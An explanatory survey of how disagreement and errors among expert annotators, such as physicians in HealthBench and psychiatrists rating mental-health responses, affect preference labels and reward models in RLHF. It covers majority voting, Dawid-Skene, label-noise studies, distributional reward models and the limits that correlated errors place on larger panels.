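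The simplest way to combine several experts' labels is a majority vote. If each expert independently mislabels 20% of choices, the majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and the majority of five 5.8%. Another option is to train on the vote shares, so that a two-to-one split becomes a label of 0.67 instead of 1. Ratings are usually averaged.

An annotator's time is sometimes better spent labeling new pairs than giving second opinions. By the rule for close choices, a label with a 20% chance of being wrong is worth 0.36 of a perfect one. The majority vote of three such labels on one pair is worth 0.63, while the same three labels on separate pairs would be worth 1.08 in total. Stiennon and colleagues likewise usually collected one label per comparison, to get through as many comparisons as possible.

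A majority vote also gives a careless physician as much weight as a careful one, and without an answer key it isn't obvious who is careless. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem in patient records. They used expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating each observer's error rates, without needing to know the true answers.

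Here is one round of a simplified version of the algorithm, with a single reliability per physician. Three physicians compare four pairs of answers. All three agree on the first two pairs, and the third dissents on the other two. The algorithm starts by assuming that each physician is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1.

1. **Estimate the labels.** On the unanimous pairs, the odds that the physicians are right are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 0.985. On the split pairs, the odds for the majority are 4 × 4 / 4 = 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.
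2. **Estimate the reliabilities.** Each physician's new reliability is the average probability that their choices were right. For the first two physicians this is (0.985 + 0.985 + 0.80 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.89. For the third it is (0.985 + 0.985 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.59.

In the next round, the probability that the majority is right on the split pairs rises from 0.80 to 0.98, because the dissenter's vote now counts for little. The rounds continue until the estimates stop changing. Physicians gain weight only by agreeing with others, so if the first two had learned the same outdated guideline, the algorithm would have discounted the dissenter for being right.

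Dawid and Skene's full method estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake. This suits factuality, where an expert may overlook many false statements but seldom object to a true one. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares the methods on three, five or seven simulated votes per item. Dawid-Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote did. A rule that gave each annotator a single weight barely beat the majority vote, perhaps because with three voters each vote is a third of the consensus used to grade it. Dawid-Skene's lead over the majority vote was 3.0 to 3.5 points when no simulated annotator was adversarial, and 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. The task was sorting products into categories, and the simulated votes were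 independent, as the method assumes.

For ratings, the plain mean is harder to improve on. Dawid-Skene treats each level of the scale as a separate class of quality. *AGORA* (2026), which studies ratings by AI judges, proves that if quality varies continuously, Dawid-Skene is not guaranteed to become more accurate than the mean, no matter how many items it learns from.

These methods need several people to label the same items, and many preference datasets have just one label per pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the model in training as the second opinion. Let p be the probability that this model assigns to the annotator's choice, and η the annotator's estimated reliability. The probability that the choice was correct is then

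w = pη / ( pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) ).

If an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 makes a choice to which the model assigns a probability of 20%, w is 0.69. Training then gives that choice a weight of 0.69 and the opposite choice a weight of 0.31. The annotator's new reliability is the average of w over all their choices.

Cao and colleagues ran RE-PO on MultiPref, a preference dataset with 227 human annotators. They estimated that most annotators were highly reliable, and the labels of the rest counted for less. MultiPref has no answer key, so this doesn't show that those annotators were wrong. In a controlled test, the team treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added errors at known rates, and the estimated reliabilities were close to the true ones. But their proof that the estimates converge assumes that the model's probabilities already match people's true preferences. They acknowledge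 that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to put high confidence in wrong labels. RE-PO trains the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model or PPO, though the same weights could be used in a Bradley-Terry loss.

### A test on the summarization data

OpenAI's summarization study provides a rough check on the whole view. On training comparisons that several trained labelers had judged, Stiennon and colleagues found that single labelers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, while the majority of three labelers did so 77% of the time.

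Independent errors would produce a gain of about this size. If two people pick the truly better summary with probabilities a and b, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so each must have been right about 84% of the time. Labelers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, so labelers must have been right about 82% of the time. The majority of three such labelers is right about 92% of the time and should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. The actual figure was 77%. By the same calculation, labelers should agree with each other 71% of the time, and they actually agreed 72% of the time.

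The calculation combines figures from different subsets, because the researchers' 73% comes only from comparisons between summaries by one supervised model. This has little effect on the prediction, which would still be between 77% and 79% if the researchers' agreement were four points higher or lower (the study's margin of error).

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats every pair as equally hard, when agreement in the study ranged from about 65% to 85%. But the gain from voting limits how much of the disagreement difficulty can explain. If all of it had come from pairs on which every labeler was guessing, the majority of three would have matched the researchers no more often than a single labeler did. Instead, the match rate rose to 77%, which suggests that voting canceled out a good part of the disagreement.

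The fit can't reveal errors that labelers and researchers share. In this calculation, the "truly better" summary is just the one that both groups tend to prefer. If both wrongly favored long summaries, the percentages could be unchanged.

The study's attempts at filtering also fit this view. For each labeler, the team found the confidence level above which choices should match the researchers' 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful, but dropping them still made the reward model less accurate. Dropping the workers who agreed least with others didn't help either. If errors are random, labels that are right 65% of the time still move the reward model toward the correct choice on average. By the rule for close choices, each is worth 0.09 of a perfect label, compared with 0.49 for one that is right 85% of the time. Filtering would have helped if some labels had been wrong more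 often than right.

### Adding random labels on purpose

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much random error a reward model can tolerate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2 preferences, which the vendor's annotators had labeled on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The team replaced some of the labels with levels drawn at random and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench.

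| Share of labels replaced | Share now pointing the wrong way | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | about 11% | 0.804 |
| 50% | about 21% | 0.757 |
| 75% | about 32% | 0.722 |
| 100% | about 43% | 0.532 |

The middle column follows from the seven-level scale. Three levels favor the wrong answer, one is a tie, and three favor the right answer, so a random label is often correct. Making half the labels random therefore reverses only about a fifth of them, close to the 20% in the worked example above, and it lowered the reward model's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. Even with three quarters of the labels replaced, the model chose correctly far more often than it would have by chance.

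Small differences in the table mean little. In a second experiment, the team moved labels one level up or down, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. Accuracy ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 and was highest when they shifted every label. Random variation between training runs could therefore explain much of the drop at 25%, but probably not the drop at 50%.

At 50%, accuracy on safety tasks fell only from 0.897 to 0.878, while accuracy on a set of deliberately hard chat comparisons fell from 0.728 to 0.636. The larger drop would worry a developer who cares about factuality, because a subtle factual error is more like a hard comparison than an easy one.

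### When hard items attract more errors

Afsharrad's team spread its random labels evenly over the data, but the main objection to the random-error view is that real errors concentrate on hard items. Suppose physicians err on 2% of easy comparisons, such as whether antibiotics cure colds, and on 40% of hard ones, such as whether a dose is slightly too high for an elderly patient. If careful physicians would prefer the better answer 90% of the time in both cases, the labels will favor it 88.4% of the time in the easy case and 58% in the hard one. The reward model's margins are then 2.03 and 0.32, so it will reward the policy about six times as much for avoiding the obvious mistake as for avoiding the subtle one, although careful physicians care equally about both. Correcting both margins with one average error rate would leave the easy one too large and the hard one too small.

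*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, to estimate how common label errors are. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's HH dataset of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 48% in SHP. But a flagged label isn't necessarily wrong, and Cleanlab may flag many items on which sensible people disagree.

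In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had eight strong reward models judge each comparison in the HH dataset. On 7% of comparisons all eight contradicted the human label, and on another 19% no more than three agreed with it. Three new annotators then judged a sample of 160 comparisons and explained their choices. Among the labels that all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected, 64% were plain mistakes. For instance, one user had said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities, and the original annotator preferred an answer that suggested board games again.

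By contrast, plain mistakes explained only 2% of contested items, those on which the new annotators disagreed among themselves. Most of the rest came from different thresholds for what counts as good enough (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions that depend on personal taste (28%). The samples were small, but they suggest that random error accounts for very little of the disagreement on contested items, though it does account for labels that nearly everybody rejects. These blatant mistakes make up at most about 5% of the dataset (64% of 7%), far less than the 39% that Cleanlab flagged.

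Researchers have proposed several remedies for errors that depend on the item. GLAD, an older method that *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) uses as a baseline, estimates how hard each item is as well as how able each annotator is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula for the probability of a correct label:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)),

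where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 55% of the time when β is 0.1, so a mistake on a hard item says little about the annotator. To estimate β, though, the developer needs several labels per item.

SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues propose in the optimal-transport paper, works with single labels. During training, it compares each label with the reward model's scores for answers of similar meaning and ignores a set share of the labels that fit worst. The team flipped labels in three datasets and tested on unaltered labels. Compared with ordinary training, SelectiveRM cut the mean squared error by about a quarter on HelpSteer (to 0.063) and by more than a third on PKU-SafeRLHF (to 0.057). The method assumes that correct labels are more consistent with their neighbors than wrong ones are,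 which the team says may not hold when errors follow a pattern. If only one specialist notices a dosing error in a familiar-looking answer, that specialist's label would be the kind that SelectiveRM ignores.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, start from a more basic difficulty. Noisy labels alone generally can't reveal how the error rate varies from item to item. If 58% of physicians prefer an answer, that could mean a clear preference with many slips or a weak preference with none. CleanRM therefore needs a small set of clean labels, which a developer could get from an expert audit or by having several people label the same items. It uses them to estimate each item's error rate and then corrects the loss. For an item with a 20% error rate in both directions, the corrected loss is

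1.33 × (loss for the observed label) − 0.33 × (loss for the opposite label).

The average of this weighted sum over the possible errors equals the loss on the true label. At an error rate of 40%, the two weights become 3 and −2. The average is still correct, but each label has a much larger effect in one direction or the other, so hard items need many more labels before these effects average out.

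The clean labels come from an audit, and on a contested item an audit is one more expert's opinion. In one of CleanRM's examples, one response gives practical help, the other offers empathy, and both are appropriate. CleanRM assumes that the true preference is for practical help and counts annotators who choose empathy as noise. That assumption is a human judgment, and the formula can't test whether it is right.

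### Annotators who contradict themselves

The most direct evidence of random error comes from people who give different answers when they judge the same thing twice. Differences in training or standards between experts can't explain these cases. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in two datasets with ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, which records how much people liked a model's responses, one annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

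In PRISM, the same person's ratings of nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. The median annotator's ratings differed this much on 56% of their own pairs, so people with many pairs were probably more consistent than people with few. In PluriHarms, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, the rate was 36% of 673 pairs, though the paired prompts were less alike. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have screened for it.

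The errors didn't cancel out, either. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence against treating inconsistency as symmetric noise. Careless clicking could still partly explain the gap, because random ratings average about 50, which lowers the scores of prompts that deserve more. But averaging more ratings of this kind would not remove the bias.

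These were ratings of preference and harm, and physicians checking facts about a drug may be much more consistent. A project could easily find out by showing each expert some of the same pairs twice. An expert who slips on a share e of choices repeats their own earlier choice with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 68% when e is 0.2. Suppose physicians repeated their own choices 95% of the time but agreed with each other only 72% of the time. Unless they were remembering their first choices, they would be slipping on fewer than 3% of pairs. With slips alone, they would agree with each other about 95% of the time, so something else would have to explain the 23-point gap.

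## The view that disagreement reflects missing information and real differences

On the second view, most disagreement between experts comes from missing information or from different standards for a good answer. The patient with a cold, for example, didn't mention their age or whether they had any other illness. One physician pictures a healthy adult and approves of answer A. Another pictures somebody with chronic lung disease, for whom a chest infection can be serious, and thinks the answer should have asked about that before ruling out antibiotics. Neither physician has made a mistake, and both would give the same judgment tomorrow. If 60% of physicians read the question the first way, ten labels will split roughly 60–40, and a thousand will split even closer to 60–40.

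### Where physicians split on HealthBench

The HealthBench grades are the largest body of evidence on disagreement among physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas first looked at why the grades, each either "met" or "not met", vary. Their model had one term for each physician's leniency, one for how often responses met each criterion, and a remainder for everything else.

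| Source of variation in the grades | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The first row shows that physicians were about equally strict, since removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of splits by only 0.06 percentage points. They may not have been equally careful, because a physician who clicks carelessly can still have an ordinary pass rate.

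Borgohain and Mariathas treat all of the remainder as disagreement, but part of it arises because some responses meet a criterion and others don't, which their model has no term for. The rate at which two physicians disagree gives a rough estimate of the size of this part. For yes-or-no grades, the variance within a case is half that rate, so about 0.11, or 62% of the total variance. Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves about 60% for disagreement over particular cases. The rest of the remainder, about 22% of the total, reflects real differences between responses that physicians judged on the same criterion.

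The criterion also explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Most disagreement therefore depends on the particular response and how it relates to the criterion, rather than on a few strict physicians or a few vague criteria.

Missing information was one of the few things that predicted disagreement. In a separate process, physicians had agreed on tags for some of the questions. One tag marked questions with missing context or ambiguous wording, and another marked those whose only uncertainty was medical, such as whether zinc shortens a cold, on which trials conflict.

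| Tag on the question | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds are the number of splits divided by the number of unanimous cases. They are 0.39 in the last row and 0.15 in the first, a ratio of 2.55 (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06).

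This result supports the idea that disagreement reflects missing information, but not the idea that it reflects real differences of opinion. If physicians often disagreed because they held different medical opinions, they should have disagreed more on questions that medicine hasn't settled, and they didn't. Perhaps they agree that an answer to such a question should express uncertainty, and can easily see whether it does.

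The tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in splits, by a measure that tends to be low for yes-or-no outcomes. But if physicians had split on the questions with missing context only as often as on those with no uncertainty, these 8,526 cases would have had about 31% fewer splits. A developer who added the missing facts would probably see a smaller reduction. Physicians may have graded the questions with missing context on different criteria from the others, such as whether the response asked for more information, and HealthBench physicians split most often on criteria of that kind.

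### How much of this could be slips

Random error could also account for much of the unexplained disagreement. About 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, so a typical disagreement is one against one, with no majority to suggest who was wrong. No physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate pattern noise, in which a physician reacts to a case in a stable but personal way, from occasion noise, in which the same physician might grade the same case differently at another time.

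Repeat grading would separate them. Ghafouri and colleagues propose dividing the variance in annotations into one part that comes from people contradicting themselves and another from people who are consistent but differ from each other. For yes-or-no grades the calculation is simple:

share of disagreement due to slips = (rate at which physicians contradict themselves) / (rate at which they contradict each other).

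If HealthBench physicians changed 10% of their grades on a second look, slips would account for 44% of their disagreement (10 / 22.5). Borgohain and Mariathas cite two studies of pathologists that suggest the share could be high. In the first, pathologists repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time on breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding. In the other, agreement on such cases was 48%, only slightly lower. Borgohain and Mariathas guess from the first study that occasion noise makes up 20% to 40% of the HealthBench remainder.

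Slips could even explain why physicians split more often on questions with missing context. If every case had one right grade and physicians erred independently, an error rate of 7% would produce the 13% split rate on clear questions, and an error rate of 17% would produce the 28% split rate on incomplete ones. Physicians may well slip more often when a question is confusing. But questions with medical uncertainty are presumably hard too, and physicians split on them no more often than on the easy ones.

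In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists independently labeled 50 cases from a benchmark for AI systems that support molecular tumor boards, the meetings where specialists use a tumor's genetic profile to help choose a treatment. One oncologist matched the benchmark's label every time and the other matched 34 times, for a kappa of 0.553. Seven of the 16 disagreements concerned missing clinical information. In those cases, the first oncologist applied the benchmark's definitions strictly, whereas the second may have followed their own preferred practice. Both had the same incomplete record, so they disagreed because they used different rules for handling missing facts.

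### What general annotators disagree about

Differences in standards are much easier to find in ordinary preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examines the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including the HelpSteer2 ratings that its developers had dropped because annotators disagreed too much. The annotators were crowdworkers, not domain experts. Quadratic-weighted kappa for their preferences was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred different answers on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

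The team read samples of these contested pairs and sorted them by cause. One pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
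| Refusals: what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: one answer refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: both answers refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

An underspecified task allows several valid readings. For example, one user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model described itself as a robust server. In the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. More votes would not show which answer the user wanted.

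Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and different readings, which contradicts the usual treatment of disagreement as noise. However, the samples were small, and the researchers inferred the causes from the answers. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so length will look like a plausible cause even when an annotator misclicked. When three of the researchers classified some pairs independently, they agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6.

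These were also judgments of which answer was better overall, and factual errors were only one part of that. The last row of the table, which is the closest to factuality, covers mistakes that some annotators missed or thought less serious than others did. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a group of integers. One answer named Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other named the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither method finds a generator by itself, so a crowdworker without number theory had little basis for choosing between them. A mathematician could have settled that dispute. But if the developer asks which answer is better overall, mathematicians will also differ over length and format, which their expertise won't resolve.

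### Experts with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists each rate 360 responses and interviewed them about their reasons. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 had written the responses to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and other problems. The psychiatrists first attended a 90-minute session in which they practiced and discussed their differences, then rated eight qualities of each response on 5-point scales with written descriptions.

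The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight criteria. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Correctness, defined as conformity with clinical evidence, is the criterion closest to factuality, and its correlation was 0.204. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised that figure to 0.434. Reaching 0.75 would take about twelve psychiatrists, and even then the average might reflect a mixture of standards. The psychiatrists disagreed more on responses about suicide and self-harm than on those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

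The lowest figure, 0.087, was for how clearly a response stated the limits of AI. Psychiatrist C gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while psychiatrist A used 3, 4 and 5, a pattern that random error can't produce. In the interviews, C said they gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

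Jafari and colleagues object that an average of such ratings matches no expert's judgment. The effect on a reward model is more one-sided, because only differences between scores matter. Among the 332 responses to which C gave a 2, C's rating adds the same amount to every average, so the other two psychiatrists' ratings determine their order. C's demand for an explicit reminder almost disappears from the training signal.

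The study is weaker evidence about correctness, because nothing explains that disagreement as clearly as C's uniform scores explain the disagreement over limits. Each psychiatrist rated each response once, so slips could account for some of it, and the ICC also falls when most answers are similarly good. It is also unclear whether C's outlook was as consistent as Jafari and colleagues believe. They read C's high scores on the two harm scales as a sign that C expected more harm than the others did. But they also describe 5 as the best score on every scale, which would mean that C thought the responses were safer than the others did.

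HealthBench's physicians differed far less in strictness. They only had to decide whether a response met a stated criterion, which leaves less room for a personal standard than a 5-point scale does.

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) adapted a small language model to imitate each expert's scores, using a few examples per expert. The experts, three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry, had scored 438 AI-written business proposals based on patents. The model's score exactly matched the expert's on 36% of proposals for technical validity and 33% for specificity, but on only 10% for competitive advantage, 6% for whether the need was real, and 4% for innovativeness. They argue that a judge can assess the first two mostly from the proposal's text, while the last three require outside knowledge or value judgments.

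If that is right, factuality would be fairly easy to judge for an expert who has the evidence in hand and harder for one who must rely on memory. But judging market size also requires outside knowledge, and the model matched the experts' market-size scores on 34% of proposals. The lowest match rates may also be due more to the model than to the experts, because a model that often gives scores the experts rarely use will seldom match them.

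When the team gave one of its adaptation methods the experts' written criteria as well as their backgrounds, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts and rose for one. Lin and colleagues suspect that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words. They also note that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may be partly rationalizations.

One result from the study supports random error as an explanation for the disagreement. When the experts scored some of the proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. The changes could be slips or real changes of mind. These shares would fit as few as eight scores, so the sample may have been tiny.

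### What better instructions can settle

Clearer instructions can sometimes remove a difference in standards between annotators, which voting can't do. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) had three expert annotators judge AI answers to questions about images. In pilot rounds, some annotators objected to details that nobody could verify. One questioned whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, which the picture didn't show. The team rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, and explained what those were in visual, reasoning and knowledge tasks.

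With the new instructions, all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct 75% of the time, up from 61%. The rate at which any two annotators disagreed therefore fell from 26% to about 17%. If the items were comparable, roughly a third of the disagreement about correctness had come from unclear standards, even though the team had hired the annotators for their expertise. The share of comparisons between answers without disagreement also rose, from 63% to 75%.

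Discussion before rating didn't lead the psychiatrists to agree. But they were judging how a chatbot should respond to a person in distress, and one told the interviewers that "there's no blood test for a good response". Annotators answering a question about a picture can at least check their answers against the picture.

Higher agreement also has a drawback if it comes from ignoring small problems. Under the new instructions, an annotator should overlook a doubtful detail about a puddle, which is harmless, but a physician who followed the same rule might overlook a dose that is slightly too high. Yasunaga and colleagues report how often the annotators agreed, but we can't tell from that whether they also missed more errors.

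### What a reward model learns from a split vote

Reward models are usually trained on majority votes, which hide these splits. A three-to-two vote produces the same label as a five-to-none vote, so the loss pushes the two answers' scores apart equally hard in both cases. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on majority labels and, separately, on every annotator's label. They then measured each model's confidence on new pairs as the probability it gave to the answer it scored higher.

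| Training labels | Dataset | Pairs on which annotators agreed | Pairs on which they split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | MultiPref | 0.786 | 0.798 |
| Majority | HelpSteer2 | 0.751 | 0.722 |
| Every annotator's | MultiPref | 0.669 | 0.663 |
| Every annotator's | HelpSteer2 | 0.718 | 0.678 |

With majority labels, the MultiPref model was slightly more confident on contested pairs than on pairs where annotators agreed. Its probability of 0.798 on the contested pairs corresponds to a score margin of 1.37, while an even split would correspond to a margin of zero. Training on every label made the models less confident overall but hardly helped them distinguish the two kinds of pair. Split votes are a reason to train for smaller margins, but on a new pair the model has to predict from the text alone that people would disagree.

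A distributional reward model tries to predict the disagreement as well as the score. In the version that Zhang and colleagues propose, the network gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. An annotator's preference between A and B is then a random draw from a normal distribution with

mean = μ_A − μ_B and variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where ρ allows for the fact that people tend to judge similar answers similarly. A draw between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything higher as a strong one. Training brings the predicted shares of these labels close to the shares that annotators actually gave.

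Say A leads B by 1 on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, 84% of annotators should prefer A and almost none should prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, only 60% should prefer A, and 23% should prefer B. An ordinary reward model could give A the same lead in both cases.

The team looked for contested pairs by checking for a small difference in means combined with large standard deviations. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the new model reached 0.615, against 0.458 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. Both models picked the preferred answer 66% of the time.

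On HelpSteer2, a different design did best at finding contested pairs. It predicts what share of annotators will give each score from 1 to 5, and treats an answer as divisive if both 1s and 5s are likely. Its AUROC was 0.648, again about 0.16 above a Bradley-Terry model. Predicting the share for each score may suit the data better than assuming a normal distribution. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which introduces a newer distributional model, reports that human ratings often form clusters or opposite camps instead of scattering around a mean. A normal distribution would center on 3, a score nobody gave, if half the experts gave an answer 1 and half gave it 5.

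Part of the 0.16 gain comes from the ordinary models doing slightly worse than guessing. Measured from chance (0.5), the improvement is 0.115 on MultiPref and 0.148 on HelpSteer2. It may be smaller still for physicians, because a distributional reward model can't represent disagreement that it can't predict. When Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict splits in HealthBench from numerical representations of the text, they scored 0.485, slightly below chance.

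Even with a good prediction of disagreement, the developer must still choose a single reward for PPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing contested pairs or treating them separately. That seems sensible for style, but for factuality it could discard a lone specialist's correct objection, since the spread of opinion doesn't show whether someone made a mistake, someone knew more, or the experts had different standards.

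### Evidence of a fact or authority over a standard

How a developer should handle a split among experts depends partly on why the experts' judgments count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the developers' own judgments to cases the developers have no time for, as Coyne thinks they did in OpenAI's summarization and InstructGPT projects. They may provide evidence about something the developers don't know. Or they may have authority to settle a matter because they represent the public. The last two roles call for quite different projects.

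| | Evidence of a fact | Authority over a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who should judge | People who know the subject | A random or representative sample of the public |
| What disagreement means | Somebody is probably wrong | People want different things |
| Whether high agreement is a sign of quality | Yes | No |
| How to combine votes | A majority is usually defensible | Depends on what would be fair |

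Coyne treats factual accuracy as a matter of evidence and gives the example of whether a model states the right dose of a medicine. This is right for a single statement. If two physicians disagree about whether antibiotics kill viruses, one of them is wrong, and other physicians' votes are evidence of which one.

But an expert who marks a whole answer as inaccurate has usually made several judgments. The physician with lung disease in mind had to decide what kind of patient was asking, whether each statement was true for that patient, and whether failing to ask about other illnesses was serious enough to count against the answer. The first judgment requires information that a vote can't supply, and the second is a matter of fact. The third is partly factual, because it depends on how often such an omission leads to harm, and partly a choice about how much risk is acceptable. Medical training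 helps a physician estimate the risk, but it doesn't give them a special right to make that choice for patients. Psychiatrist C made a similar choice in insisting on a reminder that the user is talking to an AI, and Jafari and colleagues point out that patients and caregivers might judge such things differently from psychiatrists.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own annotators, instructions and way of combining votes. For the question about the cold, a developer could state the patient's age and health, ask physicians only whether each statement is true, and ask a broader group how cautious the answer should be.

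The boundary is hard to draw in practice. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort HealthBench's criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones, where normative criteria call for a value judgment. By majority vote, about 70% were normative, but the individual models' figures ranged from 71% to 91%, and their kappa was only about 0.43. Physicians disagreed more often on the more normative criteria, though this explained just 1.2% of the variation. Even if the dimensions are separated, the policy needs a single reward, so somebody must still decide how heavily to penalize a false statement compared with a missing warning. Coyne acknowledges this but replies that any single reward already contains such a weighting, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

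## The view that errors annotators share do the most damage

When two physicians disagree about an answer, the developer has a sign that something may be wrong, but there is no such sign when most physicians make the same error. Suppose 90% of the physicians on a project believe that green mucus proves a cold has become a bacterial infection, which it doesn't. An answer that recommends antibiotics for this reason will win nine out of ten comparisons against a correct one. Any two of these physicians will agree 82% of the time, more often than the researchers in OpenAI's summarization study did, so a filter that removes contested pairs will probably keep these.

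In the Bradley-Terry model, the false answer then scores 2.20 above the correct one. Slips and split opinions only narrow the gap between two answers. Given enough labels, only a shared mistake produces a wide gap in the wrong direction, so the worst errors in a dataset can go unnoticed because annotators agree on them.

### Why more annotators do not help

Suppose each expert's rating is the score the answer deserves plus an error. The errors have variance s², and any two experts' errors on the same answer have a correlation of ρ. The sum of n errors then has a variance made up of n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of ρs². Dividing by n² gives

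variance of the average = s² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first doesn't depend on n, so the variance never falls below ρs².

| Experts | Variance if errors are independent | Variance if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s² | s² |
| 3 | 0.333 s² | 0.533 s² |
| 100 | 0.010 s² | 0.307 s² |

If the correlation between experts' errors (ρ) is 0.3, going from 3 experts to 100 reduces the typical error of their average only from 0.73s to 0.55s, where s is the typical error of one expert. The average of 100 experts is then about as accurate as that of 3.3 independent ones, and no panel can do better than 1/ρ independent experts.

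If every expert's rating is off by b on average, the expected squared error of their mean rating is b² + s² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], and adding more experts doesn't reduce b² at all. This bias does little harm if it affects all answers equally, but if it depends on something in the answer, such as its tone, it can change which answer scores higher.

When a shared bias leads most annotators to prefer a false answer, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. Suppose a false answer should score 0.3 below a true one, but annotators unknowingly give it a bonus of 0.5 because it sounds confident. It then scores 0.2 above the true answer, so a single annotator picks it 55% of the time. A majority of three picks it 57% of the time, a majority of 101 about 84%, and a majority of 1,001 nearly always.

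Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect in a panel of nine language models. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72% of pairs, while a simulation of independent judges with the same individual weaknesses predicted about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them. Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, even when the weights were calculated from the correct answers.

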